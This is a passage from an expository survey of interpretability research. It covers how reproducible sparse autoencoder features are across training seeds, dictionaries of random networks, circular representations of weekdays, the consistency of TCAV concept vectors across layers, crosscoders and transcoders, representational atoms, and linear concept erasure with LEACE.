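Training runs shared only 42 per cent of 32,768 dictionary entries for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 per cent of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Many unshared entries were easy to label. One responded to common words in formal legal language, and its label predicted where the entry was active with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Each run therefore misses interpretable entries that another run would find.

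Much depends on the activation function, as the newest and largest study confirms. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and repeated the comparison with other types. They call an entry stable if a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7) appears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5 per cent. These are some of their results for dictionaries with 16,384 entries:

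| Type | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the sum | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU, with a learned threshold for each entry | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Hierarchical TopK, trained for several values of k at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

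The most stable type of dictionary gives the worst reconstructions. Longer training made TopK dictionaries more stable only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of their entries were still unstable after 10 billion pieces of text. Gerasimov and colleagues got a more stable dictionary by pooling the entries of several runs, keeping the most reproducible ones and training them briefly as a new dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

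They also found that removing unstable entries affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable entries to compensate for their lower activity. Labels mentioned substrings of words for 39 per cent of unstable entries and 11 per cent of stable ones. So, at least in this small model, the runs disagree mainly about minor features of spelling and punctuation.

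Unstable entries still capture some structure, though. Individual directions rarely reappeared, but the subspace they span together did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 all lay in a single plane. Separate runs almost always found the 80, but the entries for the 20 had only about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing, because different runs divided the plane differently. In such cases the plane can be identified, but not the directions within it.

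Stability doesn't prove that an entry is correct either. The sparsity penalty favours absorption whatever the starting weights, so every run could produce the same entry for "starts with S" with the same kind of gaps.

### Dictionaries of networks that have learned nothing

If a sparse autoencoder reveals what a network has learned, it should find much less in a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, in some cases keeping the trained word vectors, and then trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models' activations.

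A language model wrote a label for each of 100 entries per dictionary. Then, given the label and passages with some words marked, it judged whether the marks matched the entry's activity. In many settings, especially in the larger models, labels for random networks scored about as well as labels for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

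One explanation suggested by that result is that text is already sparse, because any given word is rare, and random layers preserve much of this structure. In one random network, the label for an entry included "adjectives describing size", but the entry's strongest examples all contained the word "small". An entry for a single word is easy to label even if the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks that did not show up in the scores. In trained networks, entries in deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, and some still had accurate labels. In random networks, entries responded to only one or a few words at every depth. Because of this difference, the researchers conclude only that a high average score is poor evidence that a dictionary is meaningful, not that dictionaries of trained networks are meaningless.

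Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the sparse autoencoder instead. In one version, the entries' directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries with such restrictions came close to ordinary ones on the usual tests:

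| Test | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few entries | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This version isn't wholly random, because a direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still get 36 per cent of its squared length from training. Even so, the last row casts doubt on treating successful editing as proof that an entry is one of the network's own concepts.

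Comparing seeds is a better test here. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, although many labels still scored well. A dictionary with fixed random directions would also fail this test. In a layer of 2,304 units, a random direction's closest match among 73,728 others typically has a cosine of only about 0.1. The stable entries of a trained network are therefore better supported than high label scores alone would suggest.

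### Circles and curves

All these tests rely on the assumption that a concept is a direction. The days of the week may not fit this assumption, because they form a cycle. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary entries with similar directions and looked at the part of each activation vector that a group reconstructs. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the seven days lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstructions, and the months did the same in another's.

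A two-dimensional representation may still be two ordinary concepts, each with its own direction. The concepts might vary independently, as latitude and longitude could, or rarely apply together, like two breeds of dog. Engels and colleagues call a representation irreducible if no rotation divides it in either of these ways.

An ideal circle of weekdays is irreducible. If Monday is at 0 degrees and each following day is 51.4 degrees further round, Tuesday and Sunday both have a horizontal value of 0.62, so they can't be distinguished on that axis alone. Their vertical values differ, at 0.78 and −0.78, but the two axes aren't independent, because a horizontal value of 0.62 leaves only those two vertical values possible. The circle is also convenient for calculation, since "two days later" is a turn of 103 degrees from any day. Engels and colleagues report that interventions on Mistral 7B and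 Llama 3 8B showed that the models use these circles for such calculations.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a study from the same year which found that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. A model can therefore contain a circle without using it for the calculation. The researchers also tested whether the points between the days mean anything. They fitted a smooth ring through the average vectors for the seven days and moved activations around it in equal increments. In layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, the output changed little near each day and a lot in between, like a series of steps. In layers closer to the output, the change was smoother.

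They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days. Adding a time of day to a sentence shifted the weekday's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a movement of the same size outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that were ambiguous between two days mostly moved the vector towards the ring's centre rather than around the ring towards the other day.

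Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They note that weekdays are themselves discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour. Bhalla and colleagues found that colours lie on a curved surface, with hue running in a circle, and that quantities such as temperature lie on smooth curves. They also cite Gurnee and others (2025), who studied how a language model counts the characters in a line of text. This count lies on an open curve, since it is not cyclic.

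Representing a count along a curve instead of a straight line leaves more room between values. If no vector may be longer than 1, a straight line of values can be at most 2 long, while a half circle of radius 1 is about 3.14 long. The same number of values can then be spaced about 57 per cent further apart, measured along the curve, and a curve that bends through more dimensions can be longer still.

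Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a dictionary can represent a curve. A few entries can span the whole space that contains the curve and combine at every point, or many entries can each cover a short stretch, like tiles. Both can reconstruct the curve well. In practice, they found an untidy mixture, with some stretches divided too finely and others covered several times.

This helps explain the disagreement between seeds. Three entries 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on a ring, because any point is a positively weighted sum of the two nearest entries. If the data fill the ring evenly, turning all three entries by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. Runs with different seeds may therefore stop at different angles, and none of the entries is a concept. Strengthening a single entry can also push the activation vector off the ring, which may be why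 changing one entry at a time often works poorly.

When values such as temperatures lie along a curve, "one concept per direction" has no definite meaning. "Temperature" would be the whole curve, "20 degrees" would be a point on it, and a dictionary entry would cover an arbitrary stretch that depends on the dictionary's size and seed. For weekdays, if Gupta and colleagues are right, seven entries would be a reasonable list, but the list would not include the order of the days. Bhalla and colleagues try to recover such structure by grouping entries based on whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other. The group then becomes the candidate for a concept, although entries that respond to several things make the grouping unreliable.

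### Who chases whom

Adding up directions also leaves out how concepts are combined. If a sentence's vector were the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks distinguish such sentences by multiplying each word's vector by a vector for its role, an idea from cognitive science called a tensor product representation.

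Suppose "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), while the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Multiplying every number in a word's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a small table, and the tables for all the words are added up. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the totals are:

- cats as subject, dogs as object: [[1, 0], [0, 1]]
- dogs as subject, cats as object: [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

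McCoy and colleagues fitted representations of this kind to the activations of seven language models. The models behaved largely the same when the fitted vectors replaced the real ones. The researchers could also move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if it had been given the changed sentence. They choose the roles in advance, so a good fit doesn't rule out other schemes.

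A sparse autoencoder could describe the same activations with separate entries for "cats as subject" and "cats as object". Covering 10,000 words in 10 roles this way would take 100,000 entries, compared with 10,010 vectors if words and roles were represented separately. McCoy and colleagues argue against such a list because their fitted equation also worked for combinations it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. If they are right, the concept "cats" corresponds to a subspace with a different direction for each role, rather than to a single direction. A rule for combining words with roles would connect these directions, but no entry in the dictionary would contain that rule.

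## Is a concept the same thing at every layer?

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary and a concept vector each describe a single layer. A researcher can find a vector for "striped" in many layers of a network, but each layer has its own units, so the weights in each vector apply to different units. The network has a single concept "striped" only if these vectors have more in common than their label.

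### From a concept vector to a TCAV score

Kim and colleagues' method treats the network as two functions that meet at a chosen layer. The lower one turns a picture x into an activation vector a, and the upper one, h, turns a into the class scores. A linear classifier learns a vector v and a constant b such that, as nearly as possible,

a · v + b > 0 for examples of the concept

a · v + b ≤ 0 for all other examples

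The dot product a · v multiplies each entry of a by the matching entry of v and adds the results. The vector v, called the concept activation vector (CAV), is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups of examples.

The influence of the concept on class k is the rate at which the class score changes as the activation vector moves along v:

S(x) = ∇h_k(a) · v

Here ∇h_k(a), the gradient, lists how fast the score for class k rises with each unit's output. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's pictures for which this influence is positive:

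TCAV = (pictures of class k with S(x) > 0) / (all pictures of class k)

Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, the concept vector is (1, 1), and the class score is A − 2·ReLU(B − 1). When B is below 1, the class score depends only on A, so S is 1. When B is above 1, the gradient is (1, −2), so S is −1. If B is 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 2 in the four pictures of a class, the TCAV score is 0.75, because S is positive for three of the four. The score uses only the sign of S, so a tiny influence counts as much as a large one.

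Vectors trained on random pictures provide a baseline score, usually close to 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues train 30 vectors for each concept and test whether their average score differs from that baseline. The method also needs a non-linear step somewhere above the chosen layer. Without one, the gradient is the same for every picture, and any single vector can only score 0 or 1.

### When two layers would agree exactly

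Nicolson and colleagues give a formal test for whether vectors in two layers do the same thing. Let f be the part of the network that turns the earlier layer's activation vector a into the later layer's. A vector u in the earlier layer and a vector v in the later one are consistent if, for every input,

f(a + u) = f(a) + v

Adding "striped" in the earlier layer must then have exactly the same result as adding it in the later layer, whatever the picture.

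Very few functions allow this. The equation requires f(a + u) − f(a) to equal v for every a, so the derivative of this difference must be zero, and f′(a + u) = f′(a). The slope of f therefore repeats whenever a moves by u. A repeating slope consists of an average, M, and an oscillation around it that adds up to zero over each repeat. Integrating both parts gives

f(a) = g(a) + Ma + c

where g repeats with period u, M is a matrix and c is a constant. M can't be zero, because f would then return to the same value after every step of u, and v would be zero.

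The proof assumes that f is differentiable everywhere, which a ReLU isn't at zero, but the result holds without this assumption. We can choose any matrix M for which Mu = v and define g(a) = f(a) − Ma. Then g(a + u) = f(a) + v − Ma − v = g(a).

With a single unit, f(a) = 2a + sin a has the required form. The sine repeats every 2π, so adding 2π to a always increases f by 4π. Adding π instead increases f by 2π − 2 sin a, which can be anything from about 4.28 to 8.28. So two vectors can be consistent at one length but not at half that length. For them to be consistent at every length, f must be linear along u. Nicolson and colleagues accept that a network could approximate a function with a repeating part, but think its period is unlikely to match a concept vector.

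A single ReLU is enough to break consistency. Suppose the concept vector adds 1 to a unit's total:

| Total a | ReLU(a) | ReLU(a + 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

No single v can equal 0, 0.5 and 1. If the total were never negative, the change would always be 1 and the vectors would be consistent. Whether they are consistent therefore depends on the activations that real inputs produce.

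Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured the mismatch in trained networks as the distance between f(a + u) and f(a) + v for small steps. For "striped" in a late layer of a ResNet-50, ordinary concept vectors had a smaller error than vectors trained on random pictures, so vectors from the two layers are related. But adjusting the later vector by gradient descent to reduce the error did not eliminate it. The remaining error was nearly the same from different starting points, which suggests that no consistent vector exists there.

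They speculate that vectors in different layers represent different components of one concept. When they generated images to match the vectors for "car", the images for earlier layers contained box-like shapes, and those for later layers contained recognisable parts of cars.

### Two layers, opposite answers

These mismatches matter more because a concept's measured influence can differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues tested this with Elements, a collection of artificial images that each contain four shapes. The classes are combinations such as "solid red squares", so the researchers know which concepts define each class. In every layer they used, the classifiers for shapes were more than 93 per cent accurate. Yet, based on the TCAV scores, "cross" seemed to make "solid red squares" more likely in one layer and less likely in the next.

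The chain rule explains how this can happen. A small step along u in the earlier layer moves the later layer along Ju, where J is the matrix of f's derivatives. If G is the gradient of the class score at the later layer, the influence is G · Ju measured in the earlier layer and G · v measured in the later one. For example, if G is (1, −2), Ju is (1, 0) and v is (1, 1), the two influences are 1 and −1, although Ju and v are only 45 degrees apart. Both vectors could still separate crosses from other shapes accurately.

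The ResNet-50 gave a similar result. Its classifiers for "striped" were more than 96 per cent accurate in all tested layers. Scores in a late layer suggested that stripes counted in favour of the classes "tiger" and, oddly, "leopard". Scores in earlier layers suggested that the network was not sensitive to stripes for these classes.

To find out how common such disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues computed a consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class:

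consistency = |2(p − 0.5)|

where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the random baseline. With eight layers, the consistency is 1 if all are on the same side, 0.5 if they split six to two, and 0 if they split evenly.

| Network | Pairs of concept and class | Mean consistency | Share at or below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network for Elements | 690 | 0.841 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 96 | 0.868 | 14% |

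If each of eight layers fell on either side at random, the mean would be about 0.27, so most layers do agree. Some of this agreement is unsurprising because neighbouring layers share most of their computation. Other layers would contradict a minority of single-layer results, and a researcher who tests only one layer can't tell which ones.

Agreement between layers doesn't show that the vectors are right, either. Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and looked for clinical concepts such as irregular streaks. The classifiers for these concepts were only 50 to 65 per cent accurate when the counterexamples were random pictures, and 60 to 75 per cent accurate when they were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

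Many of the TCAV scores agreed across layers and fitted medical expectations. But with the expert-labelled counterexamples, the vector for regular vascular structures was more similar to the vector for irregular ones than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites. This pattern disappeared with random counterexamples, so the shared counterexamples probably caused it. The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores for the medical concepts.

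### When "red" comes with "triangle"

A vector can also mix two concepts within one layer. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements that tied "red" ever more closely to "triangle", then measured the cosine between the vectors for the two concepts:

| Colours and shapes in the training images | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|
| Every combination equally common | No positive similarity |
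| Only triangles are red, but triangles can have other colours | Slightly positive |
| All red shapes are triangles and all triangles are red | Almost as high as between two vectors for "red" |

Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers. In the second, "red" did too, although colour is not part of the class definition. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so they think it probably did not use colour and that the high score for "red" is an artefact of the entangled vectors.

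However, perfect accuracy is weak evidence for this. A network that relied only on red would miss green and blue striped triangles, but one that used red as additional evidence would make no mistakes, because every red shape in these images is a triangle. Images of red striped squares could show whether the network uses colour. If it does, red should raise the score for "striped triangles" even when the shape is wrong.

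The vectors for mutually exclusive concepts often pointed in partly opposite directions, so the vector for "red" also meant "not green" and "not blue". This effect was weaker in a version of Elements with six colours instead of three. Simple geometry would produce such a difference, because equally spaced directions, like the class means in neural collapse, have a pairwise cosine of −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. The meaning of the "red" vector may therefore depend on how many other colours there are.

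Nicolson and colleagues attribute the overlap to associations in the training images. They point out that these networks have more units than concepts and that the concepts are not rare, so superposition probably isn't the cause.

A concept vector can depend on where the concept appears in the image. In a version of Elements with the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors trained on stripes at the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores for stripes at the right often did not differ from the random baseline. A single layer can therefore have several different vectors for "striped".

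### Is exact consistency too strict?

Exact consistency is too strict a test of whether two layers represent the same concept. Suppose one unit measures how much of a picture is striped, and a later unit is 1 if there are any stripes and 0 if there are none. Adding stripes to a plain picture raises the later unit by 1, but adding more stripes to a picture of a zebra leaves it unchanged. The two units fail the test, although most people would say that both represent stripes. A classifier needs nonlinear steps like this one, since linear steps alone can't make its classes separable.

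However, requiring only that the two vectors pick out the same pictures would be too lenient. In the third version of Elements, a "red" vector in one layer and a "triangle" vector in another would pass. The contradictory scores for "cross" also show that two accurate vectors can lead to opposite conclusions.

A compromise would be to let the change in the later layer, f(a + u) − f(a), vary in size but not in direction. The single ReLU in the table above would pass, because its changes of 0, 0.5 and 1 never point the opposite way. In larger layers, the permitted angle between the change and v would have to be small, since 45 degrees was enough to reverse the answer in the example. We would still have to choose that angle and decide how many pictures may fail the test.

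Nicolson and colleagues recommend making concept vectors in several layers rather than giving them up, because inconsistencies between them may reveal that the layers represent different aspects of a concept.

### Linking concepts from layer to layer

Some methods follow concepts through a network without requiring consistent vectors. Cheng and colleagues define layerwise interactions by parts of the input, so an interaction between the same parts counts as the same one in every layer. In *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025) train a separate linear classifier for each concept at each layer, then compare how often the classifiers detect a concept such as "snow" in pictures of huskies. Only the label connects the classifiers, so this method assumes that "snow" is the same concept throughout.

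Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, start without labels. Their method produces a graph of the concepts that a network uses for one class, in three steps:

1. Divide each picture of the class into regions by grouping positions with similar activations. The method starts at the highest chosen layer and subdivides each region in the layers below.
2. Pass each region through the network with the rest of the picture blanked out, and group regions with similar activations. This happens separately for each layer, and the centre of each group counts as a concept.
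3. Measure how much each earlier concept contributes to each later one, and draw a connection with that strength.

The third step extends TCAV by replacing the class score with the distance between the later layer's activation vector and the centre of the later concept. It measures how this distance changes when the earlier layer's activation vector moves along the earlier concept's vector. If the distance shrinks, the earlier concept contributes to the later one.

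In VGG16's graph for "tow truck", one layer has a concept for wheels and another for asphalt, and both contribute to a concept for "wheel on the road" in the next layer. The final layer has one concept for tow trucks and another for backgrounds such as roads and trees.

The graph doesn't show whether two layers have the same concept. A wheel concept that passed unchanged through five layers would appear as five connected concepts. A strong connection may mean that a concept has persisted or that it has become part of another, since "wheel" can also contribute strongly to "tow truck". Comparing the picture regions for the two connected concepts can help to tell these cases apart, but a person then has to decide.

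Kowal and colleagues' first step looks for regions from earlier layers inside regions from later ones, so it would find small regions within larger ones in any network. The method measures connection strengths separately, so they are better evidence that the network combines wheels and asphalt.

### One dictionary for several layers

Barez and colleagues discuss two kinds of learned dictionary that cover several layers, crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. The two kinds differ in what counts as a single feature.

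A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activation vectors of several layers and reconstructs all of them from one list of active entries:

f = ReLU(Σ_l E_l a_l + b)

â_l = D_l f + c_l

Here a_l is the activation vector of layer l, E_l and D_l are that layer's encoder and decoder weights, and b and c_l are constant vectors. Each entry has a single strength for a given input but a separate direction vector in every layer. If an entry's direction vectors are close to zero in the first four layers and long in the next five, the feature is present only in those five.

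Two layers therefore share a feature if one number can describe its strength in both. This definition is more flexible than comparing vectors, because the feature's directions in the two layers don't have to be similar. But it is still too rigid for the two units that responded to stripes. If the earlier unit has values of 1, 2 and 3 for three pictures and the later unit has a value of 1 for all three, no single entry can reproduce both exactly, because its contributions to the two layers are always in the same proportion.

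A crosscoder can also merge features that merely occur together. Suppose an early layer represents only "red" and a later layer only "triangle", and the images come from the third version of Elements. One dictionary entry could describe both. Whether training favors a shared entry depends on the sparsity penalty. If each direction has length one, two separate entries at strength 1 have a total penalty of 2. A shared entry at the same strength also has a penalty of 2 if the penalty adds its lengths in the two layers. If the penalty instead uses the length of the two directions combined into one vector, which is √2, the shared entry has a penalty of only about 1.41. The same network could therefore have one feature or two, depending on the penalty used to train the dictionary.

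Transcoders describe what a part of the network computes. An ordinary transcoder reads the input to a feedforward network and predicts its output through a sparse list of entries. In a cross-layer transcoder, each entry reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer's feedforward network and all later ones:

f_l = σ(E_l x_l + b_l)

ŷ_m = Σ_{l≤m} D_{l→m} f_l + c_m

Here x_l is the input to the feedforward network in layer l, σ is a function such as ReLU, and ŷ_m is the predicted output in layer m. If several successive layers add to the evidence for "tiger", one entry can account for all these additions, while separate transcoders would need an entry in each layer. The entry counts as one feature because the additions it accounts for all originate in a single layer.

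The origin in layer 3 may exist only in the transcoder's dictionary. The feedforward network in layer 9 computes its own output from its own input, but if this output always accompanies an earlier feature in the training data, the transcoder can attribute it to layer 3. Changing the activations between the two layers would test the attribution. If the output in layer 9 changes while the activation of the dictionary entry in layer 3 stays the same, the attribution is wrong.

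### Atoms that make up larger concepts

Hu and colleagues, who proposed a measure of angle that doesn't depend on a layer's coordinates, ask whether a human concept is made of many smaller pieces from different layers, rather than looking for one feature in several layers. They call these pieces representational atoms. A set of directions qualifies as atoms if a few of them are enough to reproduce any given activation vector and if they overlap little enough to remain distinguishable.

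They score a set of directions on fidelity and stability. Fidelity is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the directions reproduce. Stability is how close the set comes to meeting the coherence condition for a unique decomposition. Single units have high fidelity but low stability, and published dictionaries generally improve stability while reducing fidelity.

Hu and colleagues then trained several types of sparse autoencoder. In their own type, BiJumpReLU, an entry is active if its number is above a learned positive threshold or below a learned negative one. These are some of the average scores, in per cent, for the language model Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text and for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator:

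| Type | Gemma: fidelity | Gemma: stability | Stable Diffusion: fidelity | Stable Diffusion: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75.5 | 85.6 | 63.8 | 72.9 |
| TopK, 50 active entries | 88.7 | 39.3 | 81.0 | 29.7 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 | 75.2 | 82.9 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 | 85.5 | 98.5 |

BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both measures in all eight combinations of model and data. TopK's poor stability is largely due to its number of active entries. With 20 active entries instead of 50, its stability on Gemma rose to 84.9 per cent, while its fidelity fell to 79.6.

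"Stability" has a different meaning here than it does for Gerasimov and colleagues, who use it to mean that the same directions reappear when the dictionary is retrained. Hu and colleagues prove that an autoencoder with two thresholds can reproduce the activation vectors exactly if its directions are the true ones and certain limits on overlap and strength hold. Training might not find those directions, however, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the same ones will reappear after retraining.

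Memorisation can also produce high scores on both measures. A dictionary with a separate entry for each activation vector could reproduce every vector with one active entry, and it would meet the coherence condition as long as no two entries had the same or opposite directions. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B in the table had about 221,000 entries and were trained on 300,000 activation vectors per layer. This doesn't prove that they memorised their data, but dictionaries this large need to be tested on new data.

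Hu and colleagues also tested whether stable entries have a single meaning. They sampled ten entries from each dictionary, took up to ten inputs that activated each entry, and found the largest group that shared a specific meaning. An entry's score is the fraction of its inputs in that group. A language model judged the text, with human checks, and people judged the images.

Across 40 combinations of data, model and type of autoencoder, stability and this score had a rank correlation of 0.71. This supports a link, but the dictionaries also differed in other ways, including how many entries were active. The score is also biased upward for entries that respond to very few inputs, since it can't fall below 0.5 when there are only two. The test uses only inputs that activate the entry, so it can't detect the kind of gap that Chanin and colleagues found in "starts with S".

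For the comparison with human concepts, the researchers used HowNet, a database in which experts describe word meanings with basic elements called sememes. Each sememe, such as "morning" or "bacteria", has a list of words and phrases. The researchers trained a dictionary for every layer of three language models and recorded which of HowNet's roughly 123,000 entries activated each atom in the dictionary. They then compared the atoms' lists of entries with the lists for 2,135 sememes.

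Precision is the share of an atom's list that belongs to the sememe, and recall is the share of the sememe's list that the atom covers. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Only about 1 per cent of sememes had a nearly complete match with one atom, and most needed more than six atoms from different layers:

| Model | F1 of the best single atom | F1 of the best combination found | Average number of atoms |
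|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.314 | 0.809 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.349 | 0.820 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.783 | 57.6 |

Almost all the improvement came from recall, which rose from 0.232 to 0.989 in Gemma 2 2B while precision stayed at 0.691. Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer pieces of meaning that together make up human concepts.

### Could the search produce the match by itself?

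The search for combinations could produce much of this improvement even if the atoms had little to do with the sememes. For each sememe, it keeps up to 4,000 atoms whose lists have a precision of at least 0.5. It then repeatedly adds the atom that raises F1 the most, until no atom helps or it has chosen 800. It chooses the atoms using the same words that are used to score the result.

Adding atoms to a combination can easily raise its F1. If the combination covers N words, T of them correct, and the sememe has M words, then F1 = 2T/(N + M). Adding an atom raises F1 whenever the share of its new words that are correct is greater than half the current F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, an atom always helps if more than half of its new words are correct.

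Suppose a sememe has 100 of the 123,000 words, and a million atoms each respond to two random words. About 1,600 of these pairs would contain a word from the sememe, so each of its words would appear in about 16 pairs. The search could then cover the sememe with 100 pairs, each adding one correct word and one wrong one. Precision would be 0.5, recall 1 and F1 0.67, which is about twice the actual average for the best single atom. Gemma 2 2B's dictionaries have about 3.8 million entries, and each entry's positive and negative activity are separate candidates in the search.

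The real atoms aren't random pairs, so we can't use this calculation to work out how much of their score is due to chance. But it shows that comparing one atom with about 60 is a poor test of whether concepts are made of atoms. We would also expect the finding that sememes with more words need more atoms, because it takes more short lists to cover a longer one.

The individual cases are mixed. For "bacteria", the search in Gemma 2 2B used 109 atoms to cover 370 of the sememe's 371 words, or about three words per atom. It also included 49 other words, such as "game theory", "free port" and "state funeral", and the researchers judged only five of them to be clearly related to bacteria. For "district", they judged that 24 of the 36 additional words fit, even though HowNet didn't list them. The atoms were built without the experts' lists, so the "district" result is evidence that some combinations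 of atoms match a real meaning.

Hu and colleagues checked whether the search explained their result by testing whether combinations spread more widely across layers had higher F1 scores. The correlation was close to zero in all three models. But this only tests the effect of using more layers, so it leaves open the effect of choosing many atoms from millions. The near-zero correlation also weakens the case that a concept's pieces have to come from different layers, since combinations with a narrow spread matched the sememes about as well.

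Random word lists, each as long as a real sememe's word list, would provide a better comparison, like the random tags in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Another option is to choose the atoms using half of a sememe's words and test them on the other half. Even if a combination passed both tests, we still wouldn't know whether its atoms form one concept inside the network, because each layer has its own dictionary and only HowNet's list connects an atom in layer 3 with one in layer 20.

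## Can one concept be removed without disturbing others?

If a network stores a concept separately, removing it should eliminate that concept's effects and no others. For example, removing stripes should lower the score for "tiger" without affecting how the network tells a lion from a horse. Removal is a stronger test than reading the concept with a probe, because a probe can also read concepts that the network doesn't use or that can't be changed without disturbing others.

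### Erasing a concept with one formula

Linear concept erasure changes a layer's activation vectors so that linear classifiers can no longer predict a concept from them. One early method, iterative null-space projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the part of every vector that the classifier relied on, and trains a new classifier on the rest. It repeats this many times, and each round removes at least one dimension, along with any other information stored there.

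Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the loop with a single formula. They proved that linear classifiers trained with the usual kinds of error do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, makes these averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors:

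r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

Here m is the mean activation vector. W stretches the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the stretching. Subtracting the result from x removes that part.

Belrose and colleagues compared INLP and LEACE by using each to erase information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, a language model with 768 units per layer. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds, and classifiers could still predict the part of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

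### Overlapping directions and correlated concepts

Suppose a two-unit layer represents stripes along s = (1, 0) and cats along t = (0.6, 0.8). Both directions have length one, and their cosine is 0.6. The simplest way to erase stripes is to set the first unit to zero, but this also changes t to (0, 0.8). A later unit that detects cats with the weights (0.6, 0.8) now computes 0.64 instead of 1. A new probe could still detect cats perfectly, but the network's existing weights fit the old direction.

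A different projection avoids this damage by replacing every vector (x₁, x₂) with (0.75x₂, x₂), which turns s into (0, 0) and leaves t unchanged. LEACE finds this projection if stripes and cats vary independently in the data, because its stretching step makes the two directions perpendicular before it removes anything.

Correlation in the data is a harder problem. Suppose the strengths of "striped" and "cat" have a correlation of 0.6 across the pictures. After erasure, no linear combination of the units can correlate with stripes, so its correlation with cats can be at most √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. No choice of projection avoids this loss, because it results from the correlation in the pictures, not the angle between the directions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) analyses a variant called SPLINCE, which also preserves the covariance between the vectors and a second label. In this example, SPLINCE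 would have to preserve the covariance with cats by stretching what remains, which would not raise the 0.8 limit.

Belrose and colleagues tested two correlated concepts, gender and profession, by erasing gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies. A classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The typical gap between women and men in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased vectors.

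This can happen because LEACE equalises the averages over all biographies, but not within each profession. If women score 1 point higher than men among nurses and 1 point lower among surgeons, the differences can cancel overall, but a classifier can still use them.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A concept can remain in non-linear form after erasure. In the earlier one-unit example, class A produces −1 or 1 and class B produces 0. If −1 and 1 are equally common, both classes average 0, so LEACE changes nothing and the next layer's ReLUs can still separate them. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every non-linear classifier from detecting a concept, without destroying other information, is intractable unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

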